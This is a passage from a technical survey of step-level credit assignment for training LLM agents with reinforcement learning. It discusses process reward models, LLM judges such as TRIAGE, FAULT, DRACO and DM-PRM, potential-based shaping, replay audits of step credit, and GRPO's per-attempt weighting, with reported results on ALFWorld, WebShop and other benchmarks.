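Every new method beats the baselines in its own row. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable because the baselines vary so much. Scores for whole-attempt credit range from 72.8% to 85.9%, a spread about as large as GiGPO's original gain. GiGPO scored 86.7% in its own paper and 93.3% in the HGPO experiments, which used an updated training framework and a longer history. That 6.6-point increase is about four times the 1.6 points that HGPO added.

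## Can a model judge the steps directly?

Comparing outcomes can show which steps mattered only if some attempts succeed and others fail. But someone reading the transcript of attempt 4 at the February bug can see that step 4 edits the wrong line without looking at another attempt. Several training methods have a language model read the transcript and judge each step, then turn its judgments into credit. These methods can work without recurring states or restored environments, but they depend on the judge. If its errors favour some actions over others, they do not average out.

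### Process reward models

Process reward models score individual steps. Researchers first built them for mathematics, mainly to pick the best of many finished solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and OpenAI trained a model to predict the labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced human labelling with sampling. It had a model complete the solution several times from each step, and labelled the step as good if at least one completion reached the known answer.

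These labels resemble VinePPO's sampled values, but they come from a fixed model's continuations, so they fit the policy less well as training changes it. A flawed step can also earn a good label if a later step corrects it. The trained scorers also transfer poorly. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which, outside their training data, these scorers did worse than ordinary prompted language models.

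Online Process Reward Learning, which Xiaoqian Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns step scores without step labels. Alongside the policy, it trains a second language model on pairs of attempts in which one did better than the other. The score of a step is

$$r_t \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the policy, and β is a constant. Training pushes the total score of the better attempt above that of the worse one, so an action scores well if the second model has become more likely to take it than the earlier policy was. The pairs constrain only the totals. If there were enough pairs to fix the total for every possible attempt, the split between steps would follow, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Real training has far fewer pairs, so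 the split also depends on how the second model generalises.

Hindsight methods use the outcome in another way. Suppose an agent reads the tests in half of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time when it reads them and 20% when it doesn't. It then succeeds 40% of the time overall, and 75% of its successful attempts include the reading. Learning that an attempt succeeded therefore raises the probability that the agent read the tests from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, this factor equals the action's expected outcome divided by the value of the state, here 0.6/0.4:

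$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} \;=\; \frac{q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), uses a language model to refine step values after an attempt ends. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues note in *DRACO* (2026) that HCAPO needs no trained attribution model. The identity behind hindsight credit assignment holds for true probabilities, but a language model that has seen the ending may treat an action as important when it made no difference.

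### Sorting steps by their role

*TRIAGE* (2026) sorts steps into four roles before it assigns credit. Decisive steps make progress that a verifier could check, such as picking up the required object. Exploration reveals something new. No-progress steps are harmless but change nothing, and regression covers both damage and pointless repetition. A language model assigns the role after reading the task and up to five steps on either side, without access to the final outcome. The credit is

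$$A_{t} \;=\; A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, c_{\text{role}}, \qquad c = (1,\; 0.5,\; -0.1,\; -0.5)$$

for the four roles in that order, with λ = 0.2 on ALFWorld and WebShop. The method then rescales these values across the batch.

One ALFWorld attempt shows the problem with uniform credit. The agent took 22 steps to put toilet paper on a hanger. It spent most of them examining the same toilet, checking its empty hands and walking between two places, before it opened the cabinet that held the paper. Human annotators classified four steps as decisive, seven as exploration, one as no progress and ten as regression. Because the attempt succeeded, GRPO rewards all 22 steps equally, so it reinforces the repetition as much as the steps that completed the task.

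The correction is smaller than the method's description suggests. If the GRPO advantage is +1, a decisive step gets 1.2 before the rescaling and a wasted one gets 0.9. Training would still make the ten wasted steps in this attempt more likely, though it would increase the likelihood of the useful steps more.

Even so, over ten runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, success rose from 79.6% to 87.5% on ALFWorld and from 70.1% to 77.2% on WebShop. The judge makes each training step take about 1.9 times as long, but GRPO with twice as many steps reached only 83.7% and 73.4%. When the same judge gave a single progress score instead of a role, the results were 84.8% and 72.1%. Removing the penalty for regression lowered success more than removing the bonus for exploration did.

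These gains depend on a competent judge. In a hand-labelled set of 135 steps, the hardest task was to spot regression inside successful attempts. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.1% on these steps. The same model without the reasoning scored 29.2%, and training with it lowered success to 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, below plain GRPO in both cases. The paper's analysis explains how this can happen. Let δ be the true advantage of a step minus the GRPO advantage. Adding the role credit reduces the average squared error only if

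$$0 \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[c\,\delta]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]}$$

If the judge's labels are unrelated to GRPO's errors, the right-hand side is zero and no positive weight helps.

### Agents that judge their own steps

The policy itself can act as the judge, which saves running a second model. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FAULT, in which the policy reads each finished attempt and its outcome, then lists the errors in the attempt. Each entry gives the error's type, the step number and an exact quotation from that step, and FAULT discards entries whose quotation does not match. The policy first learns this format from diagnoses by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later updates reward and penalise only the policy's actions, so it can't directly learn to escape penalties by reporting fewer errors.

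To decide how heavily to penalize each type of error, FAULT compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates how strongly each type is associated with failure. It turns these estimates into weights, with 1 for the type with the strongest association. Suppose a ten-step attempt has an error of weight 1 in step 6 and one of weight 0.5 in step 8. The total penalty is proportional to the average weight per step, (1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15, and step 6 receives two thirds of it. A cap keeps the penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure. But the weights only measure association, so an error such as wandering aimlessly could get a high weight because it tends to follow the mistake that caused the failure.

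To test which steps FAULT penalises, Zhu and colleagues had another language model read 300 failed attempts and mark the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. The step FAULT penalised most was exactly the marked step in 82 attempts (27%), compared with 21 for GiGPO. They also ranked all the steps by penalty and averaged the reciprocal of the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. This *mean reciprocal rank* is 1 if the marked step always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

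FAULT therefore matches the other model's marks much more often than chance, but its largest penalty still misses the marked step in nearly three quarters of failures. The marks are also a model's judgments, and nobody checked them by replaying the attempts with the marked step changed. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's own diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the stronger model's choice only 48% of the time, below Zhu and colleagues' target of 60%.

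FAULT still trained better agents on long tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reached 91.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.6% for GRPO and 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting checkpoint. On search questions with at most four steps, it scored 43.8%, below GRPO's 45.7% and GiGPO's 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that uniform credit does less harm in such short attempts, where the outcome is never far from the mistake.

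Long searches overflow the model's context, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask the agent, when it summarizes, to cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and they use the citations to decide which turns get extra credit. Because an agent could cite everything, the method checks each citation against the other attempts in the group. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar turns, the credit rises further. If both successful and failed attempts cite them, the turn loses its bonus. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite them, the turn can receive a stronger penalty.

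On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit reached 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one, averaged over three seeds. A baseline that also writes summaries but gives uniform credit reached 32.1% and 36.9%. Much of the gain comes from the check against outcomes. Without it, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below the uniform-credit baseline. With random citations instead of its own, it scored 32.5%. The test set has only 83 questions, which gives a single accuracy near 40% a standard error of about five points, so the smaller differences between these variants mean little.

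### Rubrics without a known outcome

Many tasks have no test suite or answer key, so they may have no recorded outcome to divide among the steps. DRACO, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, trains agents without recorded outcomes. A judging model reads the instruction and the group's attempts, then writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, for each task. For each attempt, it marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps responsible. An attempt with p passes and f failures receives a reward of (p − f)/(p + f), and GRPO computes an advantage A from the rewards as usual.

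DRACO next divides this advantage among the steps. The quality $Q_j$ of step j is the share of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed. Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality. If $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and N the total over all steps, each token of step j receives

$$a_j \;=\; A\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

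In an attempt with A = 1 and three equally long steps of quality 1, 0.5 and 0, the steps' tokens get advantages of 2, 1 and 0, which average to the original 1. Long steps gain no extra influence, and no step's credit has the opposite sign to A. The bad step in this good attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0, whereas a method that added or subtracted credit could penalise it.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on AppWorld, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Success rose from 69.4% to 85.3% on the normal test set, compared with 80.0% for GRPO with the true test results. On the harder set, it rose from 49.7% to 61.5%, compared with 59.9% for GRPO. A judge that can't see the answers can thus be competitive with a real verifier, although a judge stronger than the policy also adds information that a pass or fail does not contain. When the policy judged its own attempts,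 it reached 81.1% on the normal set. The paper doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so small differences are uncertain.

Step credit helped on both task sets only when the criteria were specific. With rubrics written for each task, it raised success from 82.1% to 85.3% on the normal set and from 59.3% to 61.5% on the harder one. With a single fixed rubric for all tasks, it raised success by 0.8 points on the normal set and lowered it by 1.1 points on the harder one. A general criterion rarely identifies a particular step. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task success doesn't prove that the credit reached the right steps.

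### One question per step

In the simplest design, the judge decides only whether a step made progress. Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, does this with a *decision model*, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. They use a commercial one, Jev 1.13, without further training. The model receives the task, the log of the attempt and one question for each step. The last line of the log records whether the attempt succeeded, so a false entry there could mislead the model.

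Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that step t of attempt i made progress. DM-PRM standardises it and adds it to the advantage of whichever training method is in use:

$$c_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}, \qquad A'_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + w\,c_{i,t}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group, and w is the weight of the judgement. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large credits when all the scores are similar. If μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.2, a visit to a new room that scores 0.48 gets a credit of +1.65, while an action that has no effect and scores 0.06 gets −0.45.

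This worked on ALFWorld but failed in a pilot run on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge rightly gives most purchases low scores. Searches are easier to get right, so they score higher. The table shows the average scores in the first iteration, when the mean over all steps was 0.20. It also shows the credits those scores would give if the standard deviation were 0.3, which is an invented figure.

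| Action on WebShop | Average score | Credit with one baseline for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.46 | +0.87 |
| Open a product | 0.25 | +0.17 |
| Select an option | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Buy | 0.08 | −0.40 |

The agent could only succeed by buying, but it learned to browse instead. Over three iterations, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts. The individual scores were reasonable on their own, but comparing purchases with searches made buying seem like a bad choice in general.

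Fan and colleagues therefore gave each kind of action its own baseline:

$$c_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}-\mu_{\text{kind}}}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

If purchases average 0.08, one with a score of 0.38 now gets +1.0, and one with a score of 0.05 gets −0.1. The credits for each kind of action add up to zero within a group, so they can teach the agent which product to buy but do not favour searching over buying in general. The agent learns that choice from the outcome. A click that has no effect counts as the most common kind of action on its page, so it still compares badly with real actions of that kind. On WebShop, Fan and colleagues also lowered the weight w from 1 to 0.3, because at full weight the agent did not learn to buy until late in training.

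They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each method, except GRPO on WebShop, which they ran twice. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |

DM-PRM's improvement over GRPO is far larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over GiGPO is less certain. In familiar rooms the lead is 3.7 points, but the standard deviation between runs is above 3 points for both methods. On WebShop, GiGPO's standard deviation is 7.6 points. Most WebShop test goals also occur in training. On a split without this overlap, DM-PRM reached 77.0% and GRPO 69.2%, with one run each.

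A control experiment on ALFWorld shows that it matters how the steps are judged. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that gave 0 to invalid actions, exact repeats and actions without effect, and 1 to everything else. The agent began looking around and checking its inventory, which scored 1 but didn't help with the task. After 60 iterations, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM, again with one run each. The decision model cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took up less than 2% of the training time.

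### When every attempt fails

In the first iteration of these experiments, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups. Every return in such a group is zero, so neither GRPO nor GiGPO learns anything about the task from it. A judge can still separate the useful steps from the useless ones. In the nine ALFWorld groups, steps that reached a new place or opened or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the top tenth by credit. DM-PRM also learned faster, reaching 80% success in validation after 70 iterations, compared with 120 for GiGPO. GRPO did not reach 80% in 150 iterations.

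Judged credit loosens Davis and Recht's condition that the model must already be able to produce a correct response. A policy can learn to find and open a fridge before it has ever completed a task that involves one. But when every attempt in a group fails, the outcomes provide no check on the judge, so its mistakes have the most influence in these groups.

Whether a method helps here depends on how the judgement enters the update.

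| Method | Judge | Does the judge know the outcome? | Use of the judgement | Signal when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE | Separate language model | No | Added to the advantage | Yes |
| FAULT | The policy | Yes | Subtracted as a penalty | Yes |
| Self-Credit | The policy | No, but outcomes adjust its citations | Multiplies the advantage | No |
| DRACO | Separate language model or the policy | No | Replaces the outcome, then divides the advantage | Yes, if rubric scores differ |
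| DM-PRM | Decision model | Yes | Added to the advantage | Yes |

Self-Credit adds nothing because any weight times an advantage of zero is still zero.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds have the same problem, and they become common later in training. During FAULT's training on ALFWorld, the share of all-failure groups fell from 46.3% to 5.6%, while the share of all-success groups rose from 11.6% to 70.3%. The judge then mostly flags wasteful steps in successful attempts. By the end of training, attempts averaged 12 steps with FAULT and about 22 with GRPO, partly because fewer FAULT attempts failed and ran to the step limit.

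### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can change which policy is best. If an agent earns something for every useful-looking search, it may do better by searching for ever than by finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that avoids this. It gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

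$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the critic's predictions did in attempt 4. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at the task. *Potential-based shaping* therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even if the potentials are badly wrong. An agent that gains potential by entering a promising room loses it when it leaves the room or when the attempt ends.

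The guarantee requires each action's credit to include later rewards as well as its own. Suppose a dead end has a high potential, so the agent gains reward by entering it and loses reward a few steps later. If training credits the action of entering only with its immediate gain, the agent learns to enter, and the loss is assigned to later actions that could no longer avoid it.

DM-PRM's credit is not potential-based, and Fan and colleagues say that it can change what the policy converges to. A high score for a search is never subtracted later, and each score counts only for its own step. Suppose that buying now succeeds 30% of the time and browsing further succeeds 20% of the time, so buying has an expected outcome reward 0.1 higher. If the judge scores browsing 0.38 higher, as in the first WebShop iteration, adding its raw scores to the outcome reward with a weight above about 0.26 gives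 browsing the higher total. The judge's scores for purchases would improve if the agent learned to choose products well, but an agent that has stopped buying gets little practice at choosing them.

The baseline identity does not show that such credit leaves the gradient unbiased, because it covers only quantities settled before the agent acts. TRIAGE argues that its role labels are admissible baselines, but a role depends on the action it describes. DRACO keeps the total push on an attempt the same, but it can still move credit from a good step to a bad one. FAULT limits the harm from misplaced credit in two ways. Its cap keeps every successful attempt's reward above that of every failure, and the strength of its penalties rises early in training and then falls to zero, so the last updates follow the outcome alone. A version with constant penalties reached 79.1% on ALFWorld instead of 91.0%,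 although the two runs also differed in other respects.

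## Do step credits find the steps that caused the outcome?

The methods in the last two sections trained better agents, but that doesn't show that their credit went to the steps that mattered. Four claims about a step can each be true without the others: it was correct, it caused the outcome, a different action there would have rescued a failed attempt, and crediting it improves training.

A step can be correct without affecting the outcome, and an incorrect step can help. Reading the tests at the February bug changes nothing if the agent would have written the same fix anyway, while the error message from a mistyped command may lead the agent to the right file. Suppose an action leads to success 25% of the time, and that one of four alternative actions always leads to success and the other three never do. The alternatives do no better on average than the original action, so the step seems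 to have had no effect, but one of them would probably have rescued the attempt. Training with uniform credit still works, even though uniform credit contains no information about which step caused the outcome.

### What replay can identify

Restored-state replay tests the second claim directly. Zhang's survey of credit assignment defines the effect of an action a as

$$\Delta(q;\rho) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R^{a} - R^{a'} \;\big|\; \text{same state},\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\,\big]$$

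Here a′ is an alternative action drawn from a stated distribution q, and ρ covers everything after the action: the policy that continues, the step limit, the verifier and the sources of randomness. The survey shows that the average difference between replayed branches is an unbiased estimate of this effect if both branches start from the same restored state, both actions are possible there, and both branches share the same ρ. The state includes hidden parts, such as files and web sessions.

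A step's effect therefore depends on the choice of q and ρ. In the invented figures for step 4 of the February bug, the policy wrote the real fix 30% of the time, the hard-coded answer 20% and the wrong edit 50%. The wrong edit has an effect of −1 compared with the real fix, and −0.3 compared with the policy's usual mixture of edits. The verifier's errors also change the effect that replay measures. The faulty test passes 80% of real fixes, every hard-coded answer and no wrong edits. If this test scores the replays, the wrong edit's effect is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 compared with the real fix, and 0 − (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) = −0.44 compared with the usual mixture.

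Without replay, a trainer can only compare attempts that took different actions in the same state. This works if every action compared had some chance of being taken, and if nothing hidden influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If there was a hidden influence, it may be impossible to tell from the logs even whether a step's credit should be positive or negative. The survey proves this with an abstract example.

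Suppose the site comes in two versions, each served half the time, and the log doesn't record which one the agent saw. The agent clicks the left button in version 0 and the right button in version 1, and always succeeds. The log never contains the result of clicking the other button, so it is equally consistent with two different worlds.

| Version | Logged click and result | Other button in world A | Other button in world B |
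|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left, success | Right would succeed | Right would fail |
| 1 | Right, success | Left would fail | Left would succeed |

In world A, the right button works in both versions and the left button in only one, so clicking right instead of left raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. In world B, it lowers the chance by the same amount. Both worlds produce identical logs, however many attempts the agent makes, so a judge reading them could only guess from its general knowledge of websites. Methods that compare attempts with the same latest observation have the same problem. If the attempts differ in a relevant way that the observation doesn't show, the comparison can reverse the credit as well as make it noisier.

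### Correct steps and consequential steps

Most tests of step judges compare them with human opinions of whether each step was correct. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains such opinions for 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at search, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Trained annotators gave each step +1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

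These labels show that the correctness of steps is only loosely connected to the success of the attempt. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts were correct. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several searches, 14.0% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong. The smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because on hard tasks it gave up before it could make many mistakes.

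The labels also measure whether a step was correct rather than whether it caused the outcome. After an error, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If six steps build on the result of a bad search, all seven get −1, even if the attempt was already lost after the search. This rule makes the annotators more consistent, but a judge that reproduced their labels perfectly would still not identify which step lost the attempt. However, Fan and colleagues found that step judgements helped to choose the best of several finished attempts, even when a judgement of the whole attempt was already available.

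*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of steps in mathematical reasoning by sampling. It cut each solution off after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from each cut, and recorded how often the model reached its original answer. A step counted as consequential if it changed this probability by more than 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Steps with similar wording can have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first such step leaves the probability of its final answer unchanged, while the second leads to a sign error and raises that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out consequential steps did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score possible given the sampling noise. A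 model trained for this task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but not on solutions with correct ones.

Decisive steps are hard to find partly because many solutions have few of them. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned at length, 61% of its solutions had a better than even chance of ending correctly from the first step onwards.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 499 attempts by coding agents to find the files relevant to a software issue. The effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of replays. Judges still assigned blame, and they shifted it systematically when they could see the later steps. Later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged, so a judge that considers them no longer estimates the effect of that step alone. FAULT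 and DM-PRM, whose judges see the finished attempt and its outcome, may have the same bias.

### Comparing step credit with replay

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) compared two kinds of step credit with replay on ALFWorld. One was HCAPO-style hindsight credit, and the other came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that scored each step 1, 0 or −1.

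The audit began with 50 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At each step, it restored the state and tried the original action and four alternatives proposed by the policy. It ran each action three times, letting the policy finish the task every time. The measured effect of a step is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. The audit obtained this effect for 1,768 of 2,034 steps. For the rest, the policy didn't propose four different valid alternatives within 300 tries.

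The audit then checked whether steps with higher credit also had larger effects within each attempt. It used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the steps and runs from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.114 for the judge (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168) and 0.019 for hindsight credit (95% interval −0.109 to 0.081). In a test that shuffled the credits among the steps, the judge's credits matched the effects better than chance, but hindsight credit did not detectably do so. The audit did not test whether the judge was better than hindsight credit.

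Hindsight credit may have done poorly because its formula departs from the identity behind it. That identity divides the probability of an action given the outcome by the probability that the policy gave the action beforehand. The audited score instead divides by the average over all steps of the attempt, so a predictable action scores well whether or not the outcome made it more probable. The median correlation between this credit and the policy's probability for the action was 0.86. In one attempt, the agent repeatedly tried to take a cloth from a toilet although nothing happened, and the scorer gave several of these repetitions a probability above 0.9999.

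But the replay measurements were noisy too. With 15 continuations per step, the effect was distinguishable from zero for only 24 of the 1,768 steps. One success among the 15 is enough to make the measured effect non-zero (+1/3 or −1/12, depending on the branch). The measured effect was non-zero for 540 steps, and it would have been non-zero for about 537 if the observed successes had been assigned to the branches at random.

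This kind of noise pushes measured correlations towards zero. In a simulation with an intended correlation of 0.30, the average measured value was 0.127. The judge's ranking could therefore be moderately good despite its measured correlation of 0.114, although the simulation can't establish that it is.

Zhang measured how consistent replay estimates are by selecting 172 steps from 43 attempts and collecting two independent banks of replays. Each bank held 16 continuations of the original action and of each alternative, for a total of 27,520. The table compares effects estimated from part or all of the first bank with those estimated from the whole second bank. The Pearson correlation reflects the size of the effects as well as their order.

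| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The gap probably arises because the banks agree on a few large effects but order the many small ones differently. Even with 16 continuations per action, only three of the 172 effects in the second bank could be distinguished from zero, so its comparisons with step credit were imprecise. The judge's median correlation rose to 0.775, but across only 13 attempts and with an interval from 0 to 0.775. Hindsight credit's median correlation was 0.200 across 23 attempts, with an interval from −0.316 to 0.600.

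An earlier version of the paper claimed that none of the signals identified the steps that mattered better than chance, and that only 30.5% of steps had a measurable effect. It counted a signal as no better than chance if the signal's confidence interval overlapped that of a shuffled copy, but two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. The current version uses a direct test, which detects the judge's weak alignment, and attributes the 30.5% figure to the counting effect described above. The evidence therefore shows that one judge's credit was weakly related to causes, and that any relation for one form of hindsight credit was too weak to detect at this precision. It doesn't show that step credit is unrelated to causes.

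### Rescuing failed attempts

The two banks were also used to test the third claim. In each of 30 failed attempts, each of three rules picked one of four steps. The hindsight and judge rules picked the step with the lowest credit, and the third rule picked the step where the policy had been least confident. The first bank determined which alternative action to try at that step, and the second gave that action's success rate.

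| Rule for choosing the step | Success after repeating the action | Success after the alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| Policy's confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Hindsight credit | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Judge | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 |

At the steps selected by hindsight credit, switching to the alternative action raised success by 8.54 points over repeating the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. This shows that some failures were recoverable, but not that hindsight credit was needed to find the steps where switching helped. Its advantage over the random rule was 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Selecting steps by the policy's own confidence worked equally well and gave the same step in 23 of the 30 attempts.

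Zhang splits the 8.54 points into three parts. The same procedure gains about 3.75 points at an average step. Another 2.45 arise because repeating the original action did unusually badly at the chosen steps. Only 2.34 come from the alternatives succeeding more often there than elsewhere, and the interval for this part includes zero. With only 30 attempts, the test would detect a true five-point advantage of hindsight credit over the random rule slightly less than half the time.

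Including the outcome in the scorer's prompt did not detectably improve success. When the audit removed it, the rule chose a different step in seven attempts, but average success stayed at 10.2%. In a second set of replays, which let the rule choose among nearly all the steps of the same 30 attempts, success was 6.5% with the outcome in the prompt and 7.3% without it.

### How credit can help without finding causes

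These results seem to conflict with the reported training gains. On ALFWorld, DM-PRM beat GRPO by more than 20 points, and FAULT trained better agents although its largest penalty usually fell somewhere other than the marked error. One reason for the mismatch is that the audit covered neither DM-PRM nor FAULT. Credit that failed the audit could also still be useful in training.

Adding the same number to the credit of every action in a state leaves the expected gradient unchanged (the baseline identity). Suppose the actions taken in two steps have true advantages of +0.3 and −0.1, and their credits equal these advantages. Adding 1 to every credit in the second state changes the two credits to +0.3 and +0.9. This reverses the ranking of the steps, but the policy still learns the same preferences on average. Training needs credit that compares actions within a state, whereas the audit ranks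 steps across a whole attempt. Zhang makes this point and concludes that a signal can fail the audit and still train well.

Credit can also discourage bad habits that did not cause the failure. An agent may examine the same drawer five times in an attempt that was already lost. Penalising the repetition doesn't identify the cause, but it may keep the next attempt from running out of turns. Credit for reaching new places may also lead the agent to explore more and find successes that the outcome reward can then reinforce. The credit must still be selective. In DM-PRM, a simple rule that rewarded every valid, non-repeated action produced worse agents than GRPO did.

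A third source of gains is the groups in which every attempt fails, where even a weakly informative judge provides a signal that GRPO lacks. A weak signal can also add up over many steps, because its consistent part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent errors grow only with the square root of that number. Repeated errors don't cancel out, which is why the WebShop judge could train an agent to stop buying.

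Some apparent gains may come from how much a model trains rather than from which steps get credit. The audit also includes a training experiment with seven kinds of credit, including the outcome alone, the judge, hindsight credit, shuffled and inverted versions, and a coarse form of replay. The code skipped steps with zero credit, so with the same budget some runs made 112 parameter updates per round and others only 8. The earlier version of the paper attributed all the apparent differences between the trained models to this gap in updates. The current version says that the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of updates from the effect of the credit's content. A planned comparison that would have matched the size of the changes to the models never took place.

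The experiment can't settle whether step credit helps, either. The smallest differences it could reliably detect ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points. It also lacked a method known to work in the same set-up, and even training on expert demonstrations lowered success by 10.9 points.

Shuffling the credit among the steps of an attempt is a better control, because it can keep the amount of training the same. In the GACA experiments, success dropped after such a shuffle, which suggests that the placement of credit mattered in that method. But a shuffle is a weaker test when it leaves the credit of many steps unchanged. In Zhang's experiment, it changed the credit of 90.4% of steps for hindsight credit but only 26.0% for the judge, because many of the judge's scores were identical.

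### Are more attempts enough?

Developers could avoid these problems by using only the outcome and sampling more attempts. Uniform credit points in the right direction on average, needs no judge that the policy might learn to exploit, and becomes more precise with more attempts. Larger groups are also more likely to include a success. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time, compared with 27% for a group of 64. However, the larger group takes eight times as much compute, and more attempts don't help if the policy never succeeds.

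A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same amount of computation. Methods that sample continuations from every step are the hardest to justify, because in a long task the continuations can take as much computation as hundreds of full attempts. Resets take less, but with similar numbers of samples they clearly beat GRPO only on coding problems.

The evidence for judges is better. In the TRIAGE and DM-PRM experiments, adding a judge improved agents more than extending outcome-only training with GRPO. Doubling GRPO's training steps used roughly as much extra compute as TRIAGE's judge, but gave only about half of TRIAGE's gain on both ALFWorld and WebShop. DM-PRM's judge used very little compute, and agents trained with it reached a success rate on ALFWorld that GRPO did not reach in twice as many iterations.

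A small pilot in Zhang's audit found no such advantage. Three runs each used 768 training attempts over six updates and were tested on 128 tasks. Success fell from 60.2% to 54.7% with hindsight credit, from 60.2% to 56.3% with the same score computed without the outcome, and from 61.7% to 57.0% with the outcome alone. The differences between the methods are well within the noise, and six updates are too few to show which would eventually perform best. Scoring took about 6% of the computing time in the first two runs.

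Whether step credit helps probably depends on the length of the task. On searches of at most four steps, both GRPO and GiGPO did better than FAULT, so there was little reason to use a judge. The evidence for step credit is strongest in longer ALFWorld tasks, where many irrelevant actions share each outcome and groups sampled early in training often contain no success.

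## How much should each attempt at a task count?

Besides step credit, training needs a trajectory weight for each attempt. In most training code, this weight is just a divisor meant to keep updates at a steady size. Some divisors only rescale the gradient or reduce its noise, but others change which tasks and kinds of attempt the policy learns most from. This section considers only fresh attempts, which the current policy has just made. Attempts from earlier rounds need further corrections.

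### The rarer result counts more

Suppose k of the G attempts in a group succeed. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the group mean is k/G and the standard deviation σ is √(k(G − k))/G. A success lies (G − k)/G above the mean, and a failure lies k/G below it. Dividing both distances by σ gives GRPO's advantages:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

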